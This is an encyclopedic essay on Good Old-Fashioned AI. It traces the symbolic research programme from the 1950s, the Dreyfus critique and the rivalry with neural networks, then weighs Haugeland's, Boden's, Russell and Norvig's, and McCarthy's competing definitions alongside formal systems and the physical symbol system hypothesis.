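# Good Old-Fashioned AI: the symbolic picture of mind and the case that it failed as a research programme

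## Computers as symbol manipulators: the background

Good Old-Fashioned AI, or GOFAI, is the philosopher John Haugeland's 1985 name for the attempt to produce general intelligence by storing symbols that represent the world and manipulating them by explicit rules. The attempt began in the United States in the mid-1950s and set the direction of artificial intelligence research for roughly thirty years. Its best-known critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, expected trouble for it from the mid-1960s on, and by 1988 he thought the trouble had come. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, he and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, likened symbolic AI to what the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called a degenerating research programme, one that keeps adjusting its theories to known difficulties and predicts nothing new that turns out true. Neural networks, a different technology,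 now drive most of the AI that people use. How far that outcome supports the charge depends on what the symbolic approach claimed, and the claim grew out of a discovery about computers.

### Programs, symbols and rules

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out step by step. *They used physics to find patterns in information*, the Nobel Prize's popular account of the 2024 physics award, compares ordinary software to a recipe, with data as the ingredients that the instructions turn into a result. The data are bits, physical states with two possible values, which people write as 0 and 1. The electronics don't determine what a pattern of bits represents. The pattern 01000001 represents the number 65 when a program adds it to another number, and the letter A when a program displays it as text. Under another convention it could represent a chess piece, a city, or the relation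 of parent to child.

In GOFAI, a symbol is a token that a program can copy, compare and combine with other tokens, and that people take to stand for something. A rule specifies what the program does when it finds tokens in a certain arrangement. Suppose a computer stores two expressions, PARENT ANN BOB and PARENT BOB CARL, along with this rule: given any two expressions of the form PARENT x y and PARENT y z, add the expression GRANDPARENT x z. The program finds that the last token of the first expression has the same shape as the middle token of the second, and writes GRANDPARENT ANN CARL, a fact nobody typed in. It did no arithmetic, and no step depended on what a grandparent is, but a reader who knows what the tokens stand for will see that the inference is sound.

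In the early 1950s few people saw computers as symbol manipulators. Allen Newell, a physics graduate who became one of the founders of AI, came to the idea through work on simulated radar. He was at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, on a team that built a full-scale simulation of an Air Force early-warning station to study how its crew made decisions. The crew needed moving blips to watch, and no equipment existed to simulate them. Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*, describes how Newell and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw used a Card-Programmed Calculator, a forerunner of the first stored-program computers, to calculate successive air pictures and print them as maps. The marks on the maps stood for aeroplanes, which showed that computers "could do more than arithmetic". Herbert Simon, who wrote the memoir, was a political scientist by training and later a Nobel laureate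 in economics. He had met Newell at RAND in 1952 and became his closest collaborator.

The new view met with indifference more than opposition. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that most computer specialists of the 1950s admired the machine because it could encode anything as a number, even an instruction. AI researchers said that it could encode anything as a symbol, even a number. People then measured the size of a computation by counting its multiplications, and AI researchers took pride in programs that proved theorems or played games without any multiplication. Each side could have translated its description into the other's, so the choice made little formal difference. But a machine for numbers did not look like something that could think, so Newell's camp regarded the standard picture as a serious obstacle.

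Haugeland made the point more generally in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis. He said numerical calculation is "just one special case" of what computers do, and credited this insight above all to Newell, the mathematician Alan Turing and John McCarthy. If a programmer specifies exactly which symbol structures there are, which operations apply to them and under what conditions, the machine will carry out the operations whatever the symbols are about. Formal logic fits that description, and philosophers have linked logic to reasoning since Aristotle. It therefore became plausible that manipulating symbols with a larger set of rules could extend logic to thinking in general.

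A computer can run any symbol process that someone manages to specify, but this does not guarantee that anyone can specify thinking, or that thinking is a symbol process at all. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that learning and every other part of intelligence could, in principle, be described exactly enough for a machine to imitate them. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring ten researchers together for two months in the summer of 1956. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* describes this meeting as the birth of the field. McCarthy, then a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, went on to create LISP, which became the standard programming language of AI. Marvin Minsky, then at Harvard, later ran a laboratory at MIT that became one of the centres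 of the symbolic approach.

### The rival idea: learning from examples

The Dartmouth proposal also listed "neuron nets" as a topic. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit holds a number representing its activity, and each connection has a numerical strength that determines how much activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. In the simplest kind, a unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the sum reaches a threshold. To train such a network to tell cats from dogs, a programmer gives it pictures with the right answers instead of writing rules about ears or tails. After each mistake, a training procedure adjusts the strengths to make the right answer a little more likely next time. With enough examples, the network can often classify pictures that were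 not in its training set. What it has learned is stored across all the connection strengths, and there may be no single unit that stands for "cat".

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the best-known early network. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a "retina" of light-sensitive points with random connections to a layer of association units, which drive a few response units, one for each answer the machine can give. Association units that take part in a response become stronger, so the same picture tends to produce the same response later. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the machine was a room-size grid of 400 light sensors. Rosenblatt explicitly departed from the computer analogy in his account of memory. He held that experience leaves behind only new pathways, which carry a familiar stimulus to its response, and rejected the view that the brain recognises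 things by comparing them with stored, coded copies of what it has sensed. He also used probability theory instead of symbolic logic, because he wanted to analyse networks whose wiring he could describe only in outline.

Most neural networks are themselves programs on ordinary computers, so in one sense they too manipulate bits by rule. But while the bits in the family example stand for Ann and for parenthood, those in a network stand for the activity of units and the strengths of connections, and nothing in the program has to correspond to Ann. Dreyfus and his brother thought that many AI researchers had missed this distinction. They describe the researchers as reasoning that a Turing machine (Turing's mathematical model of a computer) manipulates symbols and can compute anything computable, so symbolic AI needed no further defence. This argument confuses the meaningless zeros and ones of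 the machine with the meaningful symbols of an AI program.

The two camps took some years to separate. Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets and written his dissertation on the subject. According to The Scientist, he turned to symbols because he thought networks lacked the sense of expectation that lets people fill gaps in what they perceive. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, another of the Dartmouth proposers, had mostly tried to find out how the brain manages original thought and copy it. He reported that too many of the links between neurons and problem solving were still unknown for this to work, and planned to try writing a program for a limited class of problems instead. Even Newell's "conversion experience", as he called it, was a talk from the other camp, given in September 1954 by Oliver Selfridge, whose program learned to recognise letters.

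Newell recalled that everyone went to the same conferences through the early 1960s. Then the field split into two groups that differed in several ways. One group worked with discrete symbols, chose problem solving as its typical task, looked to psychology and wanted programs that performed well from the start. The other worked with continuous quantities, chose pattern recognition, looked to the physiology of the brain and wanted systems that learned. By 1965 these were separate fields, and in 1971 the organisers of the main international AI conference decided to stop taking papers on pure pattern recognition. These differences coincided for historical reasons, and Newell insisted that they were distinct issues. Nothing prevents a symbolic program from learning, for instance, so an argument that intelligence requires learning does not count against symbols unless it is joined to a reason why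 symbols and learning are incompatible.

### A short chronology

Dreyfus and Dreyfus, critics of the programme that Newell and Simon launched, divide it into three stages of about ten years each.

From 1955 to 1965, researchers worked mainly on representation and search, or how to describe a problem in symbols and how to look for a solution among the many possible steps. By December 1955, Newell, Simon and Shaw had simulated their first program, the Logic Theorist, by hand, and they had it running on a computer the following summer. It found proofs in elementary logic. In 1957 they began the General Problem Solver, which was meant to work on many kinds of problem.

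MIT took the lead from 1965 to 1975, when Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert asked which facts and rules a program needs. Their groups worked in microworlds, small artificial domains whose objects and rules the programmer specifies completely. In the most famous microworld, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU carried out typed English commands about toy blocks. Patrick Winston's program from the same period learned concepts from examples. The researchers hoped to make such domains gradually more realistic and then combine them.

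According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, from about 1975 AI ran into the problem of everyday understanding, which the first two stages had avoided. They call this the commonsense knowledge problem. Minsky proposed "frames", data structures for stereotyped situations such as a child's birthday party, with slots for the details and default values for any that nobody mentions. The psychologist Roger Schank proposed similar "scripts". The brothers say flatly that these did not work.

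Opponents of symbolic AI drew up this division, and its stages are set out so that they lead to a dead end. Hubert Dreyfus, who had taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s before moving to Berkeley, drew on Martin Heidegger and the later Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that nobody could have a theory of the everyday world, and his prediction comes true in the third stage. Haugeland is not neutral either. In the interview with Pagondiotis, he counts himself among those whom Dreyfus inspired. Newell, who warned his readers that he was a partisan on the opposite side, put turning points at nearly the same dates but read them differently. He too has a period of small constructed puzzles from 1965 to 1975. But he describes the years from 1965 to 1980 as a broadening, in which researchers added large bodies of specialist knowledge to older search methods. In his account, the field moved on to real tasks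 from the mid-1970s with expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists in one narrow field. The Dreyfus brothers' three stages leave out expert systems, which makes the late 1970s look emptier than they were, though a program limited to one specialism does not answer a complaint about common sense.

Meanwhile, by 1970, only a few poorly funded groups still worked on neural networks, after a quarrel in which Minsky and Papert attacked the perceptron. Interest revived in the 1980s. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a network that could restore a damaged pattern to the nearest one it had stored, and in 1985 Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski extended it into one that learned the regularities in its examples. Haugeland recalled that by the middle of the decade many younger scientists were moving to neural networks, and his label "good old-fashioned"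 reflected the change. Many researchers lost interest again during the 1990s, and the Nobel Prize account dates the present revolution from around 2010, when large collections of data and much faster computers became available. Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 units and 435 connections, while the largest language models could have more than a trillion adjustable numbers by 2024, when he and Hinton shared the physics prize. Neural networks have dominated AI since the 2010s and, as Science News' *The discovery of tools key to machine learning wins the 2024 physics* (2024) notes, now underlie image recognition and chatbots such as ChatGPT.

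### Building intelligence and explaining it

Throughout this history, people often argued at the same time about whether symbol manipulation can make a machine intelligent and whether human minds work by manipulating symbols. The first is a question for engineers and the second for psychologists. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) answered yes to both with a single hypothesis, that symbol manipulation is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, but they treated the evidence for each answer separately. Programs that perform well support the claim that symbol manipulation is sufficient, while only studies of people can show whether human thought works that way.

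A program can succeed as engineering and fail as a model of human thinking, or the reverse. In 1960 the logician Hao Wang published a theorem prover that far outperformed the Logic Theorist, because he had used results from mathematical logic that no ordinary person uses. This was an engineering defeat for Newell and Simon, but their side replied that it wanted to find out how people solve such problems, so Wang's speed was irrelevant. By 1975, Newell reports, strong chess programs examined about a million positions for each move, which made them good players but poor models of human thinking.

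Researchers had reasons for treating the study of human thought and the building of intelligent programs as one project. According to Simon, Newell aimed throughout his career to understand the human mind and used programs to do so. From 1957 the two men asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems, and they took the central mechanism of the General Problem Solver from one person's transcript. McCarthy cared much less whether a program reasoned as people do, so long as it reasoned well.

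Dreyfus's argument also moves from a claim about people to a claim about symbolic programs. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggest that human common sense is a skill built up from a vast number of particular cases, and they infer that symbolic representations will fail to capture it. AI researchers who approached the field as engineering had a stock reply, that nobody builds a flying machine by simulating the flight of birds. To answer them, the argument also needs a reason to think that no symbolic program could reach the same competence in a different way from people.

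## What the label GOFAI covers

Haugeland introduced the label in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), where he held that every GOFAI theory makes two claims. The first is that people can deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, including subconsciously. The second is that this capacity for reasonable thought amounts to a faculty for internal, "automatic" symbol manipulation. Both claims are about people, but if human reasoning is a process of this kind, a computer with the right program would reason too.

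### What each claim adds

The claim about reasonable thought makes reasoning the source of intelligence in general, so it has to cover calming a child or crossing a busy road as well as proving theorems. People rarely notice themselves reasoning when they cross a road, which is presumably why Haugeland included subconscious thinking. Including it makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test, because a defender can always say that an inference nobody noticed was subconscious.

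Someone could deny that all intelligence is reasoning but still hold that reasoning is symbol manipulation. Symbol manipulation would then explain how people fill in a tax return or check a proof, but not how they cross roads. Haugeland himself came to reject the first claim. In the interview with Pagondiotis, he argued that knowing how to knit or ride a bicycle isn't a matter of having beliefs at all, and that people need the same kind of skill to master the vocabulary they reason with. If he is right, the halfway position is hard to defend, because a theory of reasoning that ignores skill omits something reasoning depends on.

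The claim about symbols supplies a mechanism for reasoning. Someone who denies only this claim still holds that intelligence is reasoning, but thinks that reasoning works in some other way. On Haugeland's reading, René Descartes is an example, because he took people to be essentially thinking things and placed thought in a mind independent of matter. A modern researcher might instead say that people reason with a neural network in which no unit stands for any particular thought. Descartes's contemporary Thomas Hobbes came much closer to GOFAI. In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) traced the computational view of thought to Hobbes's remark that reasoning "is but reckoning".

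The word "automatic" deals with an old difficulty, which Haugeland explained in the same essay. Applying the rules of reason correctly depends on what one's thoughts mean, so it seems that something in the head must understand the thoughts and apply the rules to them. But a little person in the head would also have to think, and that thinking would need explaining too. A chess computer avoids this regress because it follows the rules of the game and picks plausible moves with rules of thumb, without a little person inside who understands chess. Haugeland saw two further attractions in the comparison. A computer's decisions have physical effects without breaking any law of physics, whereas no dualist had managed to explain how an immaterial mind's decisions could do the same. There also seems to be a fact about which steps a given machine went through on a given occasion, so a hypothesis about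 its inner reasoning can be right or wrong. Haugeland raised the possibility that people just are computers, but warned that nothing very interesting is ever that simple.

*Interaction and resistance* (2016) equates GOFAI with the claim that processing symbols by their form alone is sufficient for intelligence. Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is stronger, since it holds that being a physical symbol system is necessary for general intelligence as well as sufficient. By "necessary" they meant that any system with general intelligence will turn out to be a physical symbol system, and by "sufficient" that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. Haugeland's two claims imply only that one kind of symbol system, the human kind, is intelligent. They leave open whether a Martian or a machine could be intelligent in some other way.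 An intelligent machine with no symbols inside it would therefore refute Newell and Simon's claim of necessity, while GOFAI in Haugeland's sense could still be true of people.

### Haugeland's later account

In 2006 Haugeland described GOFAI to Pagondiotis as the first serious attempt to build machines with the general, flexible intelligence of ordinary people. He said the idea behind it was that intelligence consists of a lot of factual knowledge about the world and a flexible ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from that knowledge. The 1985 claims don't mention knowledge. He probably added it because that was where the approach got stuck, since he also called finding the relevant knowledge the defining problem of GOFAI. He also shifted the emphasis from what people are to what researchers were trying to build, which makes the label wider. Someone who wants to write a generally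 intelligent symbolic program and has no opinion about human minds fits the 2006 description but not the 1985 one.

In the same interview Haugeland said that GOFAI deserved the name "paradigm" in the sense of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. A paradigm is the shared framework within which scientists choose their problems and recognise a solution. Most research solves puzzles inside the framework. If important puzzles remain unsolved for long enough, the field enters a crisis and may have to give the framework up. Haugeland had already suggested in 1981, with a "perhaps", that Hobbes's insight had at last found its home in a proper scientific paradigm. Looking back, he said that the GOFAI paradigm had dominated AI, cognitive psychology and even linguistics for about a quarter of a century.

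He also thought it had been misguided, judging by how the work got bogged down and then collapsed. He did not know whether anyone could prove its central problem unsolvable in principle. But the comparison with Kuhn's paradigms makes the field sound more united than it was. Researchers who share a paradigm ought to agree roughly on what they are trying to find out, and McCarthy, who had as good a claim as anyone to speak for symbolic AI, did not think he was studying people.

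### Neighbouring ideas

GOFAI is a thesis about what the methods of symbolic AI can explain. Programmers can use those methods, for example to schedule trains by logical rules, without holding any view about intelligence. Computationalism is the view that the mind is a computational system, so that anything running the right program would have a mind. Many people who model the mind with neural networks accept it, because neural networks also compute. GOFAI adds that the computation operates on symbols that stand for things in the world.

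In 1981 Haugeland used plain "AI" for the symbolic approach, and observed that the term was more specific than the words suggest. He explained that what mattered was whether the designers specified the product in terms of a computational structure, not what it was made of. An intelligent robot wired and programmed by IBM would probably count as AI, but an android that DuPont brewed from synthetic organic material probably wouldn't. A neural network simulated on a computer could also meet this criterion, so once research on neural networks revived, anyone who wanted to pick out the older approach needed a narrower term.

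Many later writers use the label much more loosely. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 paper, applies it to systems that run on human-programmed expertise, or "handcrafted knowledge", with expert systems as the main example. These systems do differ in practice from statistical ones, since they often fail completely when a case falls slightly outside their rules, whereas statistical systems tend to get gradually worse. But handwritten rules aren't enough to make a program GOFAI in the stricter sense, because a payroll program has them too and nobody has proposed one as an account of thought. Learning doesn't separate GOFAI from other AI either, because some symbolic programs learn, as Winston's did in the 1970s.

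Elsewhere the label has become an insult. *Don't Forget Imagination!* (2025), which itself proposes a new symbolic approach, treats "GOFAI" as an unflattering name that logic-based methods earned by falling far behind neural networks. The name can't have arisen that way, because it dates from 1985, when neural networks had no such lead.

### A broad use and a narrow one

Careful writers disagree most about how much of symbolic AI to include. In the handbook chapter *GOFAI* (2014), Margaret Boden, a philosopher and historian of cognitive science, uses the label for all of classical symbolic AI. She warns against treating it as another word for AI, which also includes connectionism, evolutionary programming and some kinds of robotics. She distinguishes technological AI, which aims at useful systems, from psychological AI, which aims at theories of the mind, and says both use GOFAI. A program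 can therefore be GOFAI in her sense even if its author has no interest in how people think.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use the term much more narrowly. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their widely used textbook, Russell and Norvig (2003) write that GOFAI "is supposed to claim" that a system reasoning logically from facts and rules about its domain can capture all intelligent behaviour. They identify it with the simplest logical agent in the book. Such an agent faces what AI researchers call the qualification problem, the impossibility of writing down every condition on which a rule depends. A kettle boils when someone switches it on, unless it is empty, the fuse has blown, the switch is broken, and so on with no obvious end. Russell and Norvig agree with Dreyfus that this is a real weakness of logical agents. They reply that systems which reason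 with probabilities suit open-ended situations better, so his critique applies to one way of programming computers, not to computers in general. They add drily that Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* would probably have drawn less attention if its title had named only rule-following logical systems that don't learn.

The two uses differ greatly. In her reading list, Boden says the 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook covers both connectionism and GOFAI, with more emphasis on GOFAI. In the earlier edition, Russell and Norvig themselves say that GOFAI corresponds to one very simple design from Chapter 7.

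The verdict on GOFAI depends partly on how the term is defined. Boden thinks that the collection in which the Dreyfus brothers published their 1988 paper underestimates GOFAI and overestimates connectionism. Her judgement is easier to defend if GOFAI is defined broadly, so that every useful symbolic program counts in its favour. Russell and Norvig say that standard designs had by 2003 addressed many of Dreyfus's complaints, including those about background knowledge, uncertainty and learning. They count this as progress for AI, but it is not obviously progress for GOFAI. Under their own narrow definition, a system that handles uncertainty with probabilities is no longer GOFAI, though under a broader one it may be an improved form of it. Critics who say that GOFAI was merely patched therefore have to decide which changes were patches and which were replacements.

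### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy changed his mind about Haugeland's book while drafting a review of it over the winter of 1986–87. His notes for *Review of John Haugland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (1986) include the complaint "Logic is ignored". In his February 1987 draft, he wrote that Haugeland had the "very idea" of AI essentially correct. In the fullest draft, from March 1987, he wrote that Haugeland had got it wrong, though he still called the book excellent and praised its fair-mindedness. The central objection was already in the first notes, so he seems to have changed his mind mainly about how much it mattered.

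McCarthy objected that Haugeland treated AI as a branch of biology when it is a branch of computer science. He compared it to linear programming, a mathematical technique for finding the best value of a quantity under constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional needs. He saw AI as the study of how a machine should decide how to achieve its goals with limited information and computing power. If every goal reduced to a problem about diets and costs, AI would be part of linear programming. On this view, GOFAI needs only the theory that computation can produce intelligent behaviour, not the theory that intelligence is computation, which was so vague that it made McCarthy nervous.

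McCarthy illustrated the difference with hormones. If hormone levels settle some human decisions through a continuous chemical process that involves no symbols, that would count against Haugeland's second claim. It would not count against McCarthy's version, because programmers could add a digital simulation of the chemistry to the symbolic reasoning, unless the chemistry was too extensive for this to be practical. McCarthy did think that human thinking was substantially computational, but he saw no reason for AI to depend on that.

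Haugeland had given a reason in the book, in a passage McCarthy copied into his draft. Haugeland wrote that the only theoretical ground for taking AI more seriously than clockwork fiction is the suggestion that our own minds work on computational principles. This is too strong, since a program's performance can also be a ground for taking it seriously. But someone who drops the claim that human minds are computational loses one reason to expect that symbol manipulation will reach general intelligence, and must rely more on what the programs have achieved.

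The two men also disagreed about what kind of claim the thesis was. Haugeland insisted that it was empirical and could turn out false. McCarthy called it "more like an open mathematical conjecture". His version is very hard to refute because it concerns all possible programs. Decades of failure to find one that behaves intelligently don't show that none exists, just as failed attempts at a proof don't show that a conjecture is false. The research programme can still be charged with degeneration, however, because researchers can pursue a true conjecture by methods that lead nowhere.

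McCarthy's complaint about logic was more practical. He wanted programs to store facts in a form that allows for uses nobody has foreseen, as people do when they learn something from a long-dead author. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which scored positions by features such as the number of kings and control of the centre. The program replayed master games and adjusted the weight of each feature until its scores predicted the masters' moves. But checkers books also contain advice that can't be expressed as a score. For example, one king can pin two ordinary enemy pieces at the board's edge by threatening to capture whichever moves forward. An opponent who leaves them stuck there until both sides have kinged their other pieces is one piece short everywhere else, and loses. The loss may come thirty moves later, which is further ahead than the program could search.

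A programmer could write in a special case for this trick, but McCarthy wanted a program that anyone could tell about it without knowing how the program worked inside. He compared writing in special cases to "education by brain surgery". He thought that logic gave AI a chance of producing such a program, and he found no discussion of logic in Haugeland's book, which gave GOFAI its name. Russell and Norvig, however, define GOFAI by the logical reasoning that McCarthy thought Haugeland had left out.

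### Whether anyone held the view

Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, went further in *GOFAI Considered Harmful (And Mythical)* (2015), calling Haugeland's description incoherent and GOFAI a myth. The description certainly fits poorly if it is meant to cover everyone who wrote symbolic programs. McCarthy rejected the dependence on psychology, and he remarked that AI researchers rarely ask what intelligence is because they spend most of their time getting computers to do particular things. Samuel's program dates from the early years of AI, but it learned numerical weights for a single game.

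Still, the view had adherents. Newell and Simon published a stronger version of it and studied people to test it. Even McCarthy, in his page notes on the book, described their General Problem Solver as a hypothesis about intelligence. Haugeland's two claims also don't contradict each other. The confusion comes mostly from using "GOFAI" both for a theory of intelligence and for every program written in a certain style. Evidence about how people think bears directly only on the theory.

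### Hard cases

Expert systems such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, were not meant to have general intelligence. Haugeland expressly set them aside because they were not meant to model the mind. McCarthy counted this omission as another of the book's mistakes. MYCIN is therefore symbolic AI, but it is GOFAI only in Boden's sense, not in Haugeland's.

A chess program counts as GOFAI in Haugeland's sense if its author offers it as part of a theory of how people think, while one that wins by brute search, as the strong programs of the 1970s did, is symbolic engineering.

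A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as "rain" and "wet grass", and the probabilities that link them. A program uses it to work out how likely each variable is given the evidence. Russell and Norvig place probabilistic reasoning outside GOFAI, but Haugeland's claims don't clearly exclude it, since the network's variables stand for things in the world and the program handles them by explicit rules.

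The label GOFAI doesn't fit AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, though at least one popular list of GOFAI applications includes it. AlphaGo searched through possible moves, as symbolic programs do, but it relied on trained neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. In 1987 McCarthy had attributed the lack of good Go programs to their inability to break a position into parts, analyse each one and work out how they interact, but nobody wrote rules for doing this into AlphaGo.

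The last case is a language model that sends its proofs to a proof checker. The checker is purely symbolic, since it accepts or rejects each step by formal rules, but the model that produces the steps is a neural network. Haugeland's claim is about the internal manipulation of symbols, so reading and writing discrete pieces of text is not enough to make the model fit it. Between reading one piece and writing the next, the network computes with levels of activity and connection strengths. Whether anything in that activity counts as a symbol depends on what makes a token stand for something.

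## Representation: how symbols are meant to carry meaning

The program that derived GRANDPARENT ANN CARL worked only by matching the shapes of tokens, so something outside the matching process must connect those tokens to parenthood. Supporters of GOFAI needed to explain how a process that doesn't use the meanings of symbols can still reach conclusions that fit those meanings, and they found most of the explanation in formal logic.

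### Formal systems

Haugeland compared a formal system to a game in which a player moves tokens according to rules. Defining such a game means specifying the tokens, the starting position and the moves allowed from each position. In peg solitaire, for instance, 32 pegs start on a board with 33 holes, leaving the centre hole empty. On each move, the player jumps one peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and removes the peg it jumped. The aim is to finish with a single peg in the centre.

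The game is self-contained, since neither the colour of the pegs nor a fire in the building affects which moves are legal. It is also perfectly definite, because a peg is either in a hole or not, and a player can check whether a move is legal by looking at a limited number of things. Haugeland called systems like this digital. He contrasted betting with poker chips and betting with tablespoons of coloured sand. A player can bet exactly 13 units in chips, but a sand bet is always slightly off, and in a complicated system such errors can spread and grow.

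Only a token's role under the rules matters, so two games that look nothing alike can be the same formal system. Haugeland described a game equivalent to peg solitaire that uses 33 dominoes and two baskets, in which the player switches certain groups of three dominoes between the baskets. Each domino corresponds to a hole in the solitaire board, and a domino in the starting basket corresponds to a peg in that hole. Every legal switch matches a legal jump, so anyone who can solve one game can solve the other by translation. If reasoning is a formal system too, it doesn't matter whether neurons or transistors carry it out, which is why GOFAI's supporters expected to learn about thinking from computers.

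An automatic formal system is a physical device that makes its own moves, like a chess set that plays with nobody touching the pieces. Computers are versatile automatic formal systems, because with the right program and enough memory one computer can imitate any other. A single computer can therefore be several machines at once, for example by shuffling ones and zeros at the lowest level, running LISP at a higher one and playing chess above that. Haugeland thought it foolish to say that only the lowest level is real.

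### Interpretation

An interpretation is a systematic assignment of meanings to the tokens. Philosophers call the formal side of a symbol system its syntax and the side that concerns meaning its semantics. Once expressions have meanings, they can be true or false, and rules preserve truth if they never lead from true expressions to a false one. A machine that starts with truths and follows such rules will therefore produce only truths, even though it responds only to the shapes and positions of tokens. Haugeland wrote that if you take care of the syntax, "the semantics will take care of itself". The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this kind of machine a semantic engine.

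Suppose a program starts with the expressions ON(a,b) and ON(b,c) and has one rule: from ON(x,y) and ON(y,z), derive ABOVE(x,z). It matches ON(a,b) to the first part of the rule, which sets x to a and y to b. The second part is now ON(b,z), which matches ON(b,c) and sets z to c. The program then writes ABOVE(a,c). If a, b and c stand for toy blocks, ON means "rests directly on", and ABOVE means "is higher in the stack than", then the program has drawn a correct conclusion about the stack.

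If a, b and c are instead people, ON means "is a parent of" and ABOVE means "is a grandparent of", the program goes through the same steps and its conclusion is again correct. The formalism determines which tokens are of the same type, how they fit together and which expressions follow from which. The interpreter supplies what the tokens stand for, which determines whether the starting expressions are true and whether the rule preserves truth. If ON and ABOVE both mean "is a friend of", the program will still write ABOVE(a,c), but this may be false because a friend of a friend is not always a friend.

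More rules leave the interpreter less freedom. If we add the expression ON(c,d) and the rule that ABOVE(x,y) and ON(y,z) give ABOVE(x,z), the program derives ABOVE(a,d). This is right for blocks, but in the family a is d's great-grandparent, so the interpreter has to change "grandparent" to something like "ancestor". If we also add a rule that nothing is ON two different things, the family reading fails, since many parents have several children. Numbers still fit if a, b, c and d are 4, 3, 2 and 1, ON means "is one more than" and ABOVE means "is greater than".

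Haugeland imagined a machine that prints strings such as =5=1÷, which is nonsense if the tokens have their usual meanings. Under one substitute code the string reads 9÷9=8, which is false, and under another it reads 1+1=2. The machine uses fifteen tokens, so there are over a trillion such codes, and most turn its output into gibberish. Finding a code that makes every line true is therefore a real discovery, and it lets a user predict from arithmetic how the machine will complete a line. The choice of interpretation isn't arbitrary, even though the tokens alone don't determine it.

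Logic and arithmetic are favourable cases because only truth matters in them. In conversation, a remark can be true and still be idiotic. Someone who answers a question about the capital of Illinois with "two plus seven is nine" makes less sense than someone who wrongly answers "Chicago". Logic's guarantee that truth is preserved therefore covers only a small part of what GOFAI set out to explain. A generally intelligent machine would also need rules that preserve good sense. Haugeland suggested calling this "nonasininity-preservation". He admitted that it was not at all clear what it would involve, and considered it one of the deepest problems in cognitive science.

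### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon's definition of a physical symbol system includes a kind of meaning. In such a system, symbols are physical patterns, expressions are structures of symbols, and processes create, change, copy and destroy expressions. The system exists in a wider world of objects, which its expressions can designate. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. For example, a file name designates a file because a computer can use the name to open or delete the file.

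In the list-processing programs that Newell and Simon began writing in 1956, a list held the addresses of other lists. Colleagues kept asking which list finally held the data, and they found it strange that none did. The lists held only symbols that designated other symbol structures. Such symbols do designate something, but only structures inside the computer.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that any system with general intelligence must be a physical symbol system, and that a physical symbol system that is large enough and organised in the right way will have general intelligence. They used "general intelligence" to mean intelligence with the scope seen in human action. Such a system can act in any real situation in a way that suits its own ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

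As evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence, Newell and Simon pointed to scores of programs that each did something intelligent in one domain. Chess programs, for example, had advanced in ten or fifteen years from merely legal play to competing with serious amateurs. But specialised programs are weak evidence about general intelligence, which may need something that no single specialised task requires. Repeated failure to get beyond narrow domains would count against the sufficiency claim but could not refute it, because a defender can always blame the particular programs.

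The sufficiency claim also has to be more than the argument from Turing machines that the Dreyfus brothers criticised. A large enough symbol system could simulate an intelligent neural network using symbols that stood only for connection strengths. Newell and Simon insisted that their hypothesis went far beyond this and was a specific claim about the architecture of intelligent systems. To test that claim, researchers have to ask whether a system's intelligent behaviour depends on symbols that designate things in the problem.

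The necessity claim would fail if someone analysed a generally intelligent system, whether a brain or a machine, and found no such symbols. Newell and Simon supported the claim by pointing to programs that modelled human problem-solving and to the lack of specific rival theories. Behaviourists and Gestalt psychologists had never shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. The lack of rivals was a fair argument in 1975, but it lost its force once neural networks offered a detailed alternative.

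Newell and Simon also compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which is important even though many diseases are not caused by germs. Doctors can use the theory to look for a certain kind of cause without assuming that they will always find it. If the symbol hypothesis works the same way, a brain without symbols would be an exception and would not refute it. But Newell and Simon's definition of "necessary" allows no exceptions. A defender can also stop relying on the claim about people, as McCarthy did. Rapaport, in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, argues that computationalists should hold that cognition is computable, not that human cognition is computation.

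### Sentences in the head

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in an inner code, often called Mentalese, which has words and a grammar but nobody speaks. On his view, to believe that the sun has set is to have a Mentalese sentence with that meaning in one's head, where it plays a certain role in producing inferences and actions. Hoping that the sun has set involves the same sentence in a different role.

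Fodor argued that a child learning a first language has to guess what its words mean and test the guesses. The child needs a medium in which to frame them, and it can't be the language being learned. One objection is that the child would then need yet another language to learn this medium, Mentalese. Fodor replied that nobody learns Mentalese, because the brain is built to run it, as a computer is built to run its machine code. His argument depends on treating learning as the testing of stated hypotheses. A neural network can learn by adjusting its connections after each mistake, which doesn't obviously involve stating hypotheses.

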